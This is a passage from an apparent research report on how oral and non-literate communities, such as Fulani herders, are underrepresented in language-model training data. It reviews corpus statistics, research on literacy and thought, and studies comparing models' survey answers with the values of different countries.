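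Adlam, an alphabet two Guinean brothers invented in the 1980s to write Fulani, is an extreme case of a script that takes many tokens to represent. Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, has included it since 2016. In the usual encoding, an Adlam letter takes four bytes. If each byte becomes a token, a letter takes four tokens, 16 to 20 times as many as an English letter, which averages a quarter or a fifth of a token. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (Fukui, 2026) also puts the disadvantage at roughly twentyfold. Because companies charge by the token, someone writing in Adlam would pay that much more to have a commercial model read a page. A model with a fixed reading length could read only about a twentieth as much text in Adlam as in English. It would also have to learn the language's words from long strings of bytes, with very few examples.

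Fukui compared four tokenizers on parallel texts in 45 scripts, such as translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and found that the number of tokens per character varied by a factor of 31.7. For some scripts, this overstates the difference in how many tokens the same content needs, because a Chinese character or an Ethiopic syllable carries more meaning than a Latin letter. He also found that 60 of the 158 scripts in current use lack complete digital support, which covers keyboards, text recognition, machine translation and tokenizers. He says 40 million people use Adlam, but that looks like a count of Fulani speakers, and most people who write Fulani use Latin or Arabic letters.

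The nephew could avoid the penalty by writing in Latin letters. But when a language is written in three scripts, its small stock of text is divided among them, and a model may learn little from text in one script that helps it with the others.

### How much text the open corpora contain

In the best-known account of the imbalance, *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* (2020), Pratik Joshi and colleagues sorted 2,485 languages into six classes by how much labeled and unlabeled data each had. The top class had seven languages, including English, Spanish and Japanese. The bottom class, called the Left-Behinds, had 2,191 languages, with more than a billion speakers in total.

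The number of languages covered has grown greatly since then. MADLAD-400, a 2023 Google corpus, covers 419 languages. FineWeb2 has about 5 billion documents in 1,868 combinations of language and script, and DCAD-2000 covers 2,282 languages, of which its builders count only 155 as high- or medium-resource. HPLT 3.0, which Stephan Oepen and colleagues released in 2025, has far more text, 30 trillion tokens, in about 200 languages. Hugging Face's FinePDFs (2025) adds 3 trillion tokens in 1,733 languages from PDF files, which governments and churches use heavily but earlier corpora mostly left out.

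FineWeb2 has little text for most of its languages. Only 203 of its 1,868 language-script combinations have at least 10,000 documents, about what a newspaper with 30 articles a day publishes in a year. Another 642 have 100 documents or fewer. For these languages, what a model learns about how speakers argue would depend on whoever happened to write those few pages.

Even when a language has plenty of text, that text can cover a narrow range of usage. Mortazavi and colleagues argue that "low-resource" is the wrong term for Persian, which has one open corpus of 72.9 billion tokens and another of nearly 20 million blog posts. But they find little private dialogue, regional usage or carefully documented colloquial text. A Persian-speaking villager who doesn't write may be no better represented than a Gujarati-speaking villager who doesn't write.

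### Text that speakers did not write

A training set can also include a language but contain little information about its speakers, which is common among the smallest languages. Sneha Kudugunta and colleagues (2023), who built MADLAD-400, inspected samples from 498 languages before release. They found significant amounts of Bible text in 141 of them and dropped 79 languages from the dataset. A Bible translation is good evidence of a language's grammar and vocabulary, and many speakers may know it by heart, but it is poor evidence of what they would say about everyday matters, such as a dispute with a landlord. A model trained on nothing else in the language would attribute the Bible's concerns and the translators' wording to its speakers.

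News in low-resource languages comes from very few publishers. *Infini-News* (2026) analyzed 1.3 billion news articles that Common Crawl had collected over ten years. In its sample of low-resource languages, some months had a single publisher and others had none. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media supply 7.0% of FineWeb2's pages in Hausa, a major language of Nigeria and Niger, and 6.8% of those in Māori, compared with 0.2% in Chinese. These figures count public broadcasters with editorial independence as state media, and such broadcasters account for most of the Hausa state media pages. In Kazakh, where the share is 5.3%, about two-thirds of the state media pages come from outlets under state control. Differences in crawling and filtering may explain part of the pattern, but a government or broadcaster that publishes steadily can clearly supply a large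 share of the text in a small collection.

Wikipedia is the other main source, and people wrote very little of some editions. Cebuano has about 20 million speakers in the Philippines and one of the largest Wikipedias in the world, with around six million articles. Sverker Johansson, a Swedish linguist, wrote a program that generated nearly all of them from databases, mostly as short entries on species and places. Joshi and colleagues, who used Wikipedia to measure unlabeled text, placed Cebuano three classes above the bottom, alongside Hebrew. In 2020, Wikipedia users discovered that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written tens of thousands of articles for the Scots edition in something like English with a Scottish accent.

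Machine translation has made such filling much easier. Jacob Judah (2025) reported in MIT Technology Review that volunteers on four African-language Wikipedias estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. These figures are impressions, and nobody seems to have made a systematic count. Judah also describes Kenneth Wehr, who took over the Greenlandic edition and found that people who did not speak Greenlandic had written nearly all of its roughly 1,500 articles, many with translation software. At Wehr's request, Wikipedia's language committee agreed to close the edition. Translation systems also learn from Wikipedia, so errors in existing articles can become training data for the software used to write new ones.

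*A Shocking Amount of the Web Is Machine Translated* (2024), by Brian Thompson and colleagues at Amazon, examined 6.4 billion sentences that exist in more than one language and found that 57.1% of them appeared in three or more. That figure covers only sentences that have a translation, though people often quote it as the machine-translated share of the whole web. The researchers infer that machines were used because sentences that appear in many languages score worse for translation quality and tend to come from short, low-value articles, which no one would pay human translators to put into eight languages.

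The problem is worst for small languages. In the study, a sentence appeared in an average of 4.0 languages for the ten languages with the most text, and 8.6 for the ten with the least. Much of the text in the second group was therefore translated from other people's writing, probably written in English and probably for advertising revenue. Such pages give a language more weight in pretraining without giving its speakers any more, yet they would look like progress in a count of languages, pages or tokens.

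### What commercial developers disclose

These figures describe public material, and developers of the leading commercial models mostly do not disclose what they train on. OpenAI reported in 2020 that about 93% of GPT-3's training text, by word count, was English, but its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the dataset. Companies may license books, buy translations or give small languages more weight, so a language's share of Common Crawl is at best a rough guide to its share of a particular model's training data.

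The models' performance gives some indirect evidence. Burkert and colleagues, who work for the AI data company RWS TrainAI, tested over 50 models in 30 languages. They had each model translate English sentences into another language and back, and other models judged how much of the meaning survived. Translation quality correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl. Some of that correlation probably arises because companies put more effort into languages with more text on the web. The penalty for small languages has shrunk with successive models, which suggests that transfer from large languages, or better data, is partly compensating for the shortage of text.

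A model can translate a language well without having a command of it. In a separate test, linguists wrote sentences whose correctness depended on points of grammar absent from English. Most models did little better than chance at spotting the errors, and they tended to accept the faulty sentences. A model with this weakness could write a fluent paragraph in the herder's name without being able to tell whether a Fulani speaker would put it that way.

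The test also leaves out many of the languages this report is about. Burkert and colleagues included only languages with a settled spelling and a widely accepted written standard, because the test needed agreed answers. They excluded Kurdish because it has two standards and two scripts. Fulfulde, which has three scripts and many regional varieties, would probably not qualify either.

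## What writing leaves out of oral communities' knowledge and values

Suppose the nephew's page gets through every filter, and thousands of other literate Fulani post pages like it. The herder herself has still written nothing. How much that matters depends on how far her views differ from theirs. If a fraction q of a population leaves no text, and a model takes the average opinion of the people who do write as everyone's, then

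error = q × (writers' average − non-writers' average).

If adults who can write and adults who can't have the same average opinion, leaving out the second group causes no error in the overall average, however large that group is. About 12% of the world's adults are non-literate, so if their support for a proposal differed from other adults' by 20 points, leaving them out would shift the worldwide average by only 2.4 points. In a village where 90% of adults can't write, the same difference would shift the village average by 18 points, and the village's opinion matters most on its own rules about wells and inheritance.

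Anthropologists and psychologists have argued since the 1960s about whether literate and non-literate people think differently, and whether writing is the cause.

### The claim that writing changes thought

Jack Goody and Ian Watt (1963), in *The Consequences of Literacy*, made the classic case that writing has a large effect. They argued that people in a society without writing pass on their beliefs in face-to-face conversation, remember what still matters to their dealings with one another, and forget the rest without deciding to. One of their examples is the founding story of Gonja, a state in northern Ghana. In the version told around 1900, the founder, Jakpa, had seven sons, one for each division whose chief could become ruler of the whole state. Two of the divisions disappeared at about that time. Sixty years later, people said that Jakpa had had five sons.

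Writing interrupts this process because the old version survives alongside the new one. Goody and Watt traced Greek history, philosophy and logic partly to readers who found contradictions in the written poems of Homer and Hesiod. They thought people in oral societies also have doubts, but that these rarely accumulate because nobody can compare today's account with the one from fifty years ago. If they were right, a model that used columnists to predict how the herder would change her mind would get it wrong, because columnists are used to having their old statements quoted back at them.

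Goody and Watt rejected the idea that non-literate people have a different kind of mind. Cole and Cole use "Goody myth" for the common belief that Goody thought literacy alone turned static societies into rational, bureaucratic and possibly democratic ones.

In *Orality and Literacy* (1982), Walter Ong, a Jesuit priest and literary scholar, made bolder claims about individuals. He listed nine features of oral thought, including that it is traditionalist, combative in tone, and situational rather than abstract. Traditionalism and verbal combativeness come close to being values, and a community with both would deliberate quite differently from Leike's mini-publics. Ong's contrast between situational and abstract thought relied heavily on interviews that a Soviet psychologist had conducted fifty years earlier.

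### Luria's interviews in Central Asia

Alexander Luria went to Uzbekistan and Kirghizia in the early 1930s, while the Soviet government was collectivizing the farms. In *The Making of Mind*, he describes comparing five groups. Secluded village women and independent peasants could not read, kindergarten trainees and collective-farm leaders had a little instruction, and women at a teachers' school had two or three years of study. His team talked with villagers at length in tea houses and around campfires, and worked the test questions into these conversations as if they were riddles.

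In one task, the interviewers showed drawings of a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet and asked which belonged together. Rakmat, a thirty-year-old peasant, kept all four, reasoning that tools are no use without wood. When an interviewer told him another man had picked out the three tools, Rakmat guessed the man already had plenty of firewood. People with only a year or two of schooling sorted by category easily.

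Another task used syllogisms. The interviewers told people that bears in the snowy far north are always white and that Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago, is there, then asked what color its bears are. A 37-year-old villager answered that he had only ever seen a black bear. When the interviewer pressed him, he said, "We always speak only of what we see," and added that he could believe a man of sixty or eighty who had seen a white bear himself.

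Luria concluded that such villagers reasoned well about things they knew but had not learned to use syllogisms. His study can't establish that reading made the difference, because the groups also differed in schooling, work and contact with outsiders, and Luria mainly credited schooling and the new kinds of work. The villager may also have been vouching only for what he or a trustworthy elder had seen, which would have been prudent when talking to visitors from Moscow in those years. Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris (2005) later found that unschooled adults in Brazil reasoned from unfamiliar premises more readily when the experimenter set the problem on another planet, which suggests that they already had the ability.

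A rule like the villager's would matter in a simulated citizens' assembly, whose members start by studying briefings on things they have never seen. Someone who followed the rule might refuse to reason from the briefing at all, but a language model prompted to play that person would probably accept the briefing and reason from it.

### Separating literacy from schooling

In most countries people learn to read at school, so comparing readers with non-readers also means comparing schooled people with unschooled ones. Scribner and Cole (1978), in *Literacy without Schooling*, avoided this problem by studying the Vai of Liberia, who had invented their own script about 150 years earlier. Between 20% and 25% of Vai men could read the script, which they had learned without attending school. They used it for letters, business ledgers and lists of who had given what at a funeral.

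More than 700 Vai adults answered questionnaires and took tests, including sorting and verbal reasoning. People with more schooling scored higher, but literacy in the Vai script made no significant difference on these tasks. Spinuzzi (2018), in notes on Scribner and Cole's 1981 book, quotes a result even harder to reconcile with the strong thesis that literacy itself changes how people think. Living in a city was the only factor consistently associated with sorting by category.

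Reading the script did help with skills close to its everyday use. Scribner and Cole taught people a simple board game and asked them to explain it to someone who had never seen it, once in person and once in a dictated letter. Vai readers gave far better instructions both ways, probably because letter writers learn to allow for a reader who isn't there. Advanced readers were also better at understanding sentences spoken as separate syllables, because the script has no spaces and readers must piece words together in much the same way. On every task, some non-literate people scored high.

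Vai men chose whether to learn the script, so those who could read it may have differed from their neighbors before they learned. Goody and Watt could also reply that the Vai lacked the kind of literacy "The Consequences of Literacy" describes, because they had letters and ledgers but no library of conflicting histories. The tests measured thinking skills, so they don't show whether Vai readers and their neighbors wanted different things.

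Drawing on research of this kind, the anthropologist Brian Street (2003), in *What's "new" in New Literacy Studies?*, criticizes what he calls the autonomous model, the belief that literacy has the same effects on thought and society everywhere. He argues that the effects depend on what people read and write, who teaches them and who has power over them. Deborah Brandt and Katie Clinton, whom he quotes, are sympathetic but think his side exaggerates local variety. They argue that people seldom invent their own ways of reading and writing, and that distant institutions often introduce the ones they use. Street largely accepts this but adds that villagers adapt what they receive.

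The evidence therefore gives little support for a general difference between literate and non-literate minds. Schooling does seem to matter, and can change values as well as test scores. Willa Friedman and colleagues (2016), in *Education as Liberation?*, followed up a Kenyan program that had offered scholarships to high-scoring girls in randomly chosen primary schools. Young women from those schools were later less willing to accept domestic violence and political authority than women from the comparison schools. Girls in both groups had reached the sixth grade, so basic literacy is unlikely to explain the difference. Because most people who cannot read had little or no schooling, a model that fills in the herder's opinions from those of literate Fulani will probably give her some opinions that they acquired at school.

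### How people keep knowledge without writing

Even where the herder and her literate neighbors want the same things, much of what they know and use in arguments may exist only in speech. The best-studied case is epic poetry. In the 1930s the American classicist Milman Parry and his assistant Albert Lord recorded singers in Yugoslavia, many of whom couldn't read. *An Annotated Reading of 'The Singer of Tales' in the LLM Era* (Varshney, 2025) reprints long passages from Lord's 1960 book to compare the singers with language models.

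Lord found that a singer composes a song as he performs it, rather than memorizing it. He produces ten to twenty ten-syllable lines a minute from phrases that already fit the meter (formulas) and stock episodes (themes), which he picks up over years of listening and imitation. He lengthens or shortens the song to suit his audience, so a transcriber has no original wording to capture. Some singers insisted that they repeated a song word for word, although the recordings differed. Lord explained that their word for "word" means an utterance, which can be anything from a single word to a whole song. A model trained on one transcript has only the version composed for one audience.

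Other traditions are much more fixed. Language Log's *The tyranny of literacy* (2025) points out that Hindus have handed down the Vedas by mouth since the second millennium BCE, using elaborate techniques to preserve the sounds. Goody and Watt also mention ritual recitals, drums and professional remembrancers as protections against change.

Jan Vansina, a Belgian historian of central Africa, worked out how far historians can trust oral traditions. In *Oral Tradition as History* (1985), he treated each one as testimony passed along a chain of speakers. He asked who performs it and when, who gains from it, and whether versions agree when they come from people who had no contact with each other. He also noticed that communities typically tell a great deal about recent generations and about their origins, but little about the time between. This gap moves forward as generations pass.

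Someone modeling living people can use a tradition that a historian would reject. The Gonja story with five sons is poor evidence about Jakpa's family, but good evidence about which divisions people in the 1950s thought could supply a ruler. Old written versions are riskier to use. British officials among the Tiv of Nigeria recorded the genealogies that people argued over in court, where ancestry affected what one man owed another. Goody and Watt report that officials were still using those lists forty years later, and that the Tiv told them the lists were wrong. The Tiv had adjusted their spoken genealogies as families grew, moved and split, without regarding this as a change. A model trained on the colonial files would reproduce the officials' version.

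The geographer Patrick Nunn argues that some oral accounts last for thousands of years. In an essay quoted on Language Log, he retells a story of the Klamath people of Oregon, in which a demon inside a volcano threw hot rocks at them until a good spirit pulled the mountain down on him and made Crater Lake. The volcano collapsed about 7,700 years ago, and Nunn thinks the story is a memory of that event, passed down through perhaps 300 generations. He and Nicholas Reid (2016) also collected stories of drowned land from 21 places on the Australian coast. They estimated how much lower the sea must have been for each story to be true, looked up when it last stood at that level, and concluded that the stories were more than 7,000 years old.

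This method dates the event, but the story could be younger. People who saw a crater or a shallow seabed long after the event could have worked out what had happened. One reader of the Language Log post made a similar point about a Welsh legend of a sunken land, where drowned tree stumps are still visible. Other readers asked how many traditions preserve no ancient event, and whether ideas from books had reached the storytellers before the collectors did. Nunn's matches make it plausible that some stories are very old, but they don't show that such stories are common.

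How a story affects its listeners' behavior matters more to a model of living people than the story's age. The Klamath guides who took an American journalist to Crater Lake in the 1880s would not look at the water, and someone who read only the myth about the lake would not learn that.

### A quarrel and its settlement

The Kpelle, who live inland from the Vai, settle many family quarrels at a gathering that the American anthropologist James Gibbs called a moot. In *The Kpelle Moot* (1963), he described a man who had inherited his dead brother's widow. The widow and his first wife did not get along. He accused the widow of taking lovers, harvesting rice without telling him and refusing him food. After a fight, he washed his hands in a basin to show he was finished with her and put her out of the house. She said he had hit her, shamed her by pulling off her headtie, and thrown her out because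 his first wife wanted it.

Relatives and neighbors crowded into a house to hear the case. An old man opened the proceedings by pacing with a rice-stirrer in his hand and calling blessings on the household, and the group answered in chorus. At a moot, the complainant speaks first, and anyone present may interrupt with questions. The mediator, a relative who also holds some office, can make anyone who speaks out of turn supply rum for everybody. At the end he states what he takes to be the group's view. In this case, it was that the husband was mainly at fault and some others had also done wrong. Those at fault had to apologize to the woman and bring her small gifts. The wronged person normally accepts such gifts in front of everyone and gives back something smaller to show that the anger is over.

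If a clerk had typed up every word, a reader could follow the accusations and the verdict, and might infer a rule that a man may not throw out an inherited wife on suspicion. But the typed names would not show who was senior to whom, who felt free to interrupt, or which relatives came and kept quiet. The clerk would also leave out the silence that helps to settle the matter when the mediator sums up and nobody objects.

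Whom people address also matters. An apology to the wife in front of her kin probably binds the husband more than the same words spoken to the mediator. The occasion affects what people are willing to admit, since these relatives expected to go on living near one another. Either spouse might have spoken more guardedly in a chief's court. The chorus, the gifts and the shared rum help people accept the verdict, though none of them is an argument a clerk could write down.

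Writing also leaves out much of ordinary conversation. Sapiens' *Why AI Will Never Fully Capture Human Language* describes how people talk over one another, compete for a turn, and use a tone of voice that can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Linguists have notations for pauses, overlaps and laughter, but these are slow to use, and few transcribers outside linguistics use them. A model trained on plain transcripts of hearings might learn to predict verdicts while learning much less about how people reach them. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) depends on knowing how people reach verdicts, because the AI has to predict who would persuade whom.

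### Text from a community and text about it

An American anthropologist wrote that account of the moot in English for other anthropologists, so it is text about the Kpelle, whereas a participant's own written account of the quarrel would be text from them. Peters, Espinoza and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world* that for many groups the available data is more often about them than from them. In their example, if the phrase "Black woman" occurs more often in outsiders' descriptions than in Black women's own narratives, a model told that it is a Black woman will answer more as outsiders imagine Black women than as Black women would describe themselves.

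People seldom name their group when they write about their own lives, so the words "a Fulani herder said" probably occur mostly in news stories, novels and aid agencies' reports, and a model trained to predict the next token learns to continue those words as outsiders do.

Outsiders also choose what to write down. Even after two years in a village, an ethnographer may depend on the few people who have time to talk to her, and she is more likely to publish a striking ritual than a conversation about the price of millet. Officials record what they need to tax and judge people. Missionaries need words for God, sin and the devil, and the nineteenth-century Yoruba Bible used the name of Eṣu, a messenger god and trickster, for Satan. Its leading translator, Samuel Ajayi Crowther, was Yoruba, so his Bible is in one sense text from the community. But a model trained on text where the name appears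 mainly in Christian writing will still learn a meaning that worshippers of Eṣu reject.

Even before translation, putting an unwritten language on paper requires someone to choose a standard dialect. Sapiens notes that this choice often reflects who holds power among the speakers more than how most of them talk. Some scholars have also published sacred stories without permission from the people who keep them, and some communities refuse to standardize their language in writing.

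Text about a community can be better evidence on some points than text by its members. An outsider may record what members find too obvious to mention or too dangerous to write under their own names. Some books are a mix of the two. *Baba of Karo* (1954) is the life story of a Hausa woman, Baba, as she told it to Mary Smith, who arranged it and translated it into English.

Text from an oral community comes mostly from members who went to school. For example, a herder's nephew who posts his elders' quarrels online may quote them fairly, but he chooses which quarrels to post and may leave out arguments he thinks are old-fashioned. To judge how well a document represents a speaker, a corpus builder would need to know who spoke, who wrote the words down, who translated them and for whom. Web corpora typically store little more than a page's address, date and language.

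### The conversations of people who write

Writing also leaves out most of what literate people say. In *AI Learns Language from Skewed Sources*, Schneier notes that language models learn from writing and from film and television dialogue, while most human speech is unscripted. Scripts are an unrepresentative substitute, since police dramas make up a quarter of prime-time television. Schneier also gives the example of Cicero, who wrote about a tenth of surviving Latin but whose works contain 70% of the surviving Roman uses of the word "republic". His writing may therefore make Romans in general look more devoted to their republic than they were.

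Schneier observes that an online quarrel stays on the web, while the spoken conversation in which the same people make up leaves no record. A model of how people would deliberate could therefore underestimate how often they forgive or give way if it is trained on the quarrels. Writing also leaves out more of the views of a herder who has argued her opinions only aloud than of a columnist who has published many of hers.

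Developers have begun to use recorded speech. The New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train its models. Some of that speech must be unrehearsed, though mostly by people who know they have an audience, and presumably in widely spoken languages that transcription software handles well.

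## Whose values language models reproduce

A model that learns about people mostly from what they write should answer questions about values more like people who write a lot than like people who write little or nothing. Researchers test this by giving a model multiple-choice questions from opinion surveys and comparing the distribution of its answers with the distribution in each group or country.

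### The first comparisons

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center's polls of Americans. They compared the probability a model assigned to each answer with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Their score for one question is

alignment = 1 − W ÷ (N − 1),

where N is the number of possible answers and W is the average number of steps along the answer scale by which one set of answers must move to become the other. If every person chooses "a great deal" and the model always chooses the next of four answers, W is 1 and the score is 0.67. A perfect match scores 1.

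Each of the 60 groups resembled the American public more closely than any of the models did. All the models were a poor match for people over 65, the widowed and frequent worshippers. Models that had only been pretrained matched poorer Americans best. OpenAI's davinci scored 0.801 for people with incomes under $30,000 and 0.777 for those with $100,000 or more. Text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback, matched the richer group better, scoring 0.708 for them and 0.692 for the poorer group.

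The davinci result is weak evidence that poor people's writing dominates the internet. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2024), by Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner, found that models' answers were close to random once the options were shuffled. A model that answers nearly at random will look most like whichever group's answers are most evenly divided.

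In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to other countries. They put 2,556 questions to one of Anthropic's models from Pew's global polls and the World Values Survey, which asks adults in dozens of countries about family, religion, politics and trust. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, but could still differ widely from theirs. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians chose it.

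In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) asked one of OpenAI's GPT models each World Values Survey question 1,000 times and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. They measured each nation's similarity to GPT as the correlation between its average answers and the model's. Across the 49 nations with the necessary data, similarity fell as cultural distance from the United States rose (r = −0.70), so distance accounts for about half of the variation in similarity. GPT's answers were least similar to those of people in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

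Similarity also rose with the share of people online (r = 0.69), as one would expect if the model had absorbed the values of people who write on the internet. But it was more strongly correlated with national income per head (r = 0.85), and rich countries differ from poor ones in too many ways for these correlations to isolate the effect of internet access.

Atari and colleagues also gave GPT a task much like the one Luria gave Rakmat, who would not separate the log from the tools. GPT had to choose which two of shampoo, hair and beard belong together. It tended to group by category (hair and beard) rather than by use (hair and shampoo), about as often as people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland did. However, the human answers came from visitors to a psychology website, except for those of the Mapuche, an indigenous people of South America, whom researchers interviewed. Nearly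 everyone in the comparison could therefore read.

### Whether newer models have changed the pattern

In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, on 144 World Values Survey questions in 66 countries and regions. They used Santurkar and colleagues' score but asked each model to state what percentage of people would choose each answer. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.862, and the older GPT-3.5 was among the lowest.

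The differences between countries remained. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.786 for Egypt. On a question with four possible answers, those scores mean its answers would have to move an average of 0.31 steps to match Americans' and 0.64 steps to match Egyptians'.

Any single set of answers will match some countries better than others, so Liu and colleagues also scored the average human answer against each country. DeepSeek-R1 matched some rich countries better than that average did, but matched most others worse, especially Myanmar, Egypt and Libya. Its answers were not particularly close to China's. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people in both countries, and found that the models resembled the Americans more overall.

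Liu and colleagues' detailed results for China and Germany allow a comparison of three generations of OpenAI's models on the same questions:

| Model | China, asked in English | China, asked in Chinese | Germany, asked in English | Germany, asked in German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.782 | 0.798 | 0.799 | 0.814 |
| GPT-4 | 0.815 | 0.853 | 0.847 | 0.877 |
| GPT-5 | 0.835 | 0.860 | 0.883 | 0.880 |

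When asked in English, the models came to fit both Germany and China better, but Germany's lead grew from 0.018 to 0.048. Two countries can't establish a worldwide trend, but they show that the average fit can improve while the gap between countries widens.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) tested advice instead of survey answers. It gave GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini ten personal dilemmas set in ten countries and scored their 840 responses against the World Values Survey. The advice was more individualist than the local population by an average of 0.76 points on the study's scale, and by 1.85 points in Nigeria. In Japan, however, the advice was more traditional than present-day survey answers. The individualist tilt was strongest on marriage and gender roles, which were at the center of the Kpelle quarrel over the inherited widow.

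A model's answers can also vary too little. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) asked models to answer as a "typical person". The models' answers fell among those of Catholic Europe on a standard map of the world's values, and clustered much more tightly than real people's answers. A model whose answers vary this little can match a country's majority while failing to represent most of the people who disagree with that majority.

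Newer models therefore seem to fit people better on average, but the tilt towards rich Western countries persists. None of these studies recalculates Atari and colleagues' correlation for a newer model, so it is hard to say how much, if at all, the tilt has weakened.

Some evidence suggests that models learn more about cultural differences than their default answers show. *The Culture Within* (2026) measured how far apart a model's internal states are when it processes material about different countries, and compared those distances with the countries' distances in the World Values Survey. It reports correlations of 0.28 to 0.54 across 903 pairs of countries, at least as high as the correlation between survey distance and geographic distance. The comparison covers only 43 countries, and a model could encode how much two countries differ without encoding what a herder in either would say.

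A resemblance to Western populations isn't always a fault. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) found that on the questions where a model came closest to WEIRD populations (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), many of its answers reflected ideas often associated with human rights. A defender of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) could add that Yudkowsky's proposal concerns what people would want after learning more, so it never aimed to match today's surveys. But the AI is supposed to work out how each person would change, starting from what she thinks now. If it starts from a columnist's opinions when it models a herder, it has assumed what it was supposed to work out.

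### Whether a language brings its speakers' values

Asking a model questions in Fulfulde may not be enough to make it answer like a Fulani speaker. When Durmus and colleagues questioned a model in Russian, Chinese and Turkish, its answers did not become most similar to those of the people who speak these languages. Its answers to questions in Russian were still closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians.

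Liu and colleagues found instead that switching from English to the local language improved the fit in over 82% of 240 combinations of model, country and prompting method. They tested newer models and used the survey's own translations, whereas Durmus and colleagues had the model translate and native speakers check the result. The gains are modest, though. In the table above, prompting in Chinese raised GPT-5's score for China by 0.025, and prompting in German slightly lowered its score for Germany.

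Their eight languages were Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, German, Russian, Vietnamese and Portuguese, which all have a great deal of text online. They also left out countries where the survey used more than one language. This made the comparison cleaner but excluded Singapore, and presumably Nigeria and India, where many speakers of smaller languages live.

Other results are mixed. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) compared three families of models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. In Google's Gemma family, models with better language skills matched speakers' opinions more closely, but the other two families showed no consistent relationship. In *When AI Speaks*, using the local language made Claude's advice more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, while GPT-5.4's stayed about the same.

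Results may differ because text in a language may not reflect its speakers' culture. *Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous et al., 2024) found that 16 models, including some trained only on Arabic, tended to prefer Western names, foods and other items even when the sentence clearly had an Arab setting. Of the Arabic sources examined, Wikipedia had the strongest Western bias. A model prompted in Fulfulde would draw on whatever Fulfulde text it had learned from, and for a small language much of that may be scripture and translated advertising.

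### GPT-5 and people who cannot read

The studies above compare whole countries or groups of Americans. *Does GPT-5 dream of (il)literate minds?* (Cınar, Robinson and Gedik, 2026) directly compares a model with non-literate people on a test of semantic fluency, in which a person names as many members of a category as possible in a minute. The categories were animals, fruits and household objects.

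The human results came from an earlier study of 24 non-literate and 20 literate Turkish-speaking adults in Ankara. GPT-5 took the test 20 times, speaking Turkish through ChatGPT's voice mode. Each time, the researchers gave it the age and education of one of the literate participants and asked it to play that person. They built networks by linking consecutive words in the lists.

| Measure | Non-literate adults | Literate adults | GPT-5 |
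|---|---|---|---|
| Words named, all three categories | 39.0 | 63.5 | 148.8 |
| Links between two words, on average | 3.55 | 4.11 | 4.53 |
| Clustering (how often a word's neighbors are linked to each other) | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Modularity (how cleanly the network splits into separate groups) | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

Cınar and colleagues see a progression in these figures, from the small, tightly connected networks of non-literate adults to the looser ones of literate adults, and then to GPT-5 as an exaggerated, "hyper-literate" case. But GPT-5 named nearly four times as many words as the non-literate adults, and a larger network tends to have longer paths regardless of how the speaker thinks. Cutting every list to the same length would have made the test fairer.

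The statistical evidence is also weak. The researchers had no network measures for individual participants, so they simulated them from group averages. In one set of tests, GPT-5 differed clearly from literate adults in path length and modularity. But when the researchers repeated the simulation 100 times, the difference in path length was significant in only 11% of runs, and the difference in modularity in only 6%.

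The study also cannot isolate the effect of literacy. The literate adults had all finished high school and were on average about seven and a half years younger than the non-literate adults, who had already spent an average of nine and a half months in literacy classes. Scribner and Cole's work with the Vai showed that the effects of schooling can easily be mistaken for effects of reading. Listing fruit also reveals very little about people's values.

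The researchers' pilot test may matter more for a simulated assembly. They had GPT-5 play the non-literate participants, saw no meaningful difference, and left those profiles out of the study. They give no figures for the pilot, but if the result holds up, telling GPT-5 that a person cannot read does not bring its lists closer to the much shorter ones non-literate people produce.

### Stories from three Indian traditions

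Paarth Singh Rathore's *Which India Survives Translation?* (August 2026) tested whether models can reproduce the content of three traditions. These were the epic of Pabuji, which priest-performers in Rajasthan sing in front of a painted scroll; the Sangam poems, which are classical Tamil literature; and Bengali folk tales. Only the Sangam poems began as a codified literary tradition. For comparison, Rathore collected English versions of 11 passages from the epic, 21 from the poems and 10 from the folk tales.

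He asked Claude Sonnet and Gemini for short pieces from each tradition, using three kinds of prompt. One named the tradition, another added details, and the third made the basic request in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali. He ran each prompt three times, which produced 54 pieces.

To compare them with the originals, Rathore used an embedding model, a program that turns a passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar content get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists a and b is

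similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For each tradition, Rathore averaged the lists of the original passages and measured how close each generated piece came to that average.

Rathore found that both models' pieces were closer to their own tradition than to the other two, with average similarities of 0.55 to 0.66 against 0.41 to 0.56. He also found similarities of 0.52 to 0.66 between each model's average outputs for different traditions, which he reads as partial homogenization. That conclusion needs a baseline, because the pieces being compared were written by the same model to the same length, and averaging several pieces tends to raise their similarity. Rathore doesn't report how similar the original traditions are to each other on the same measure.

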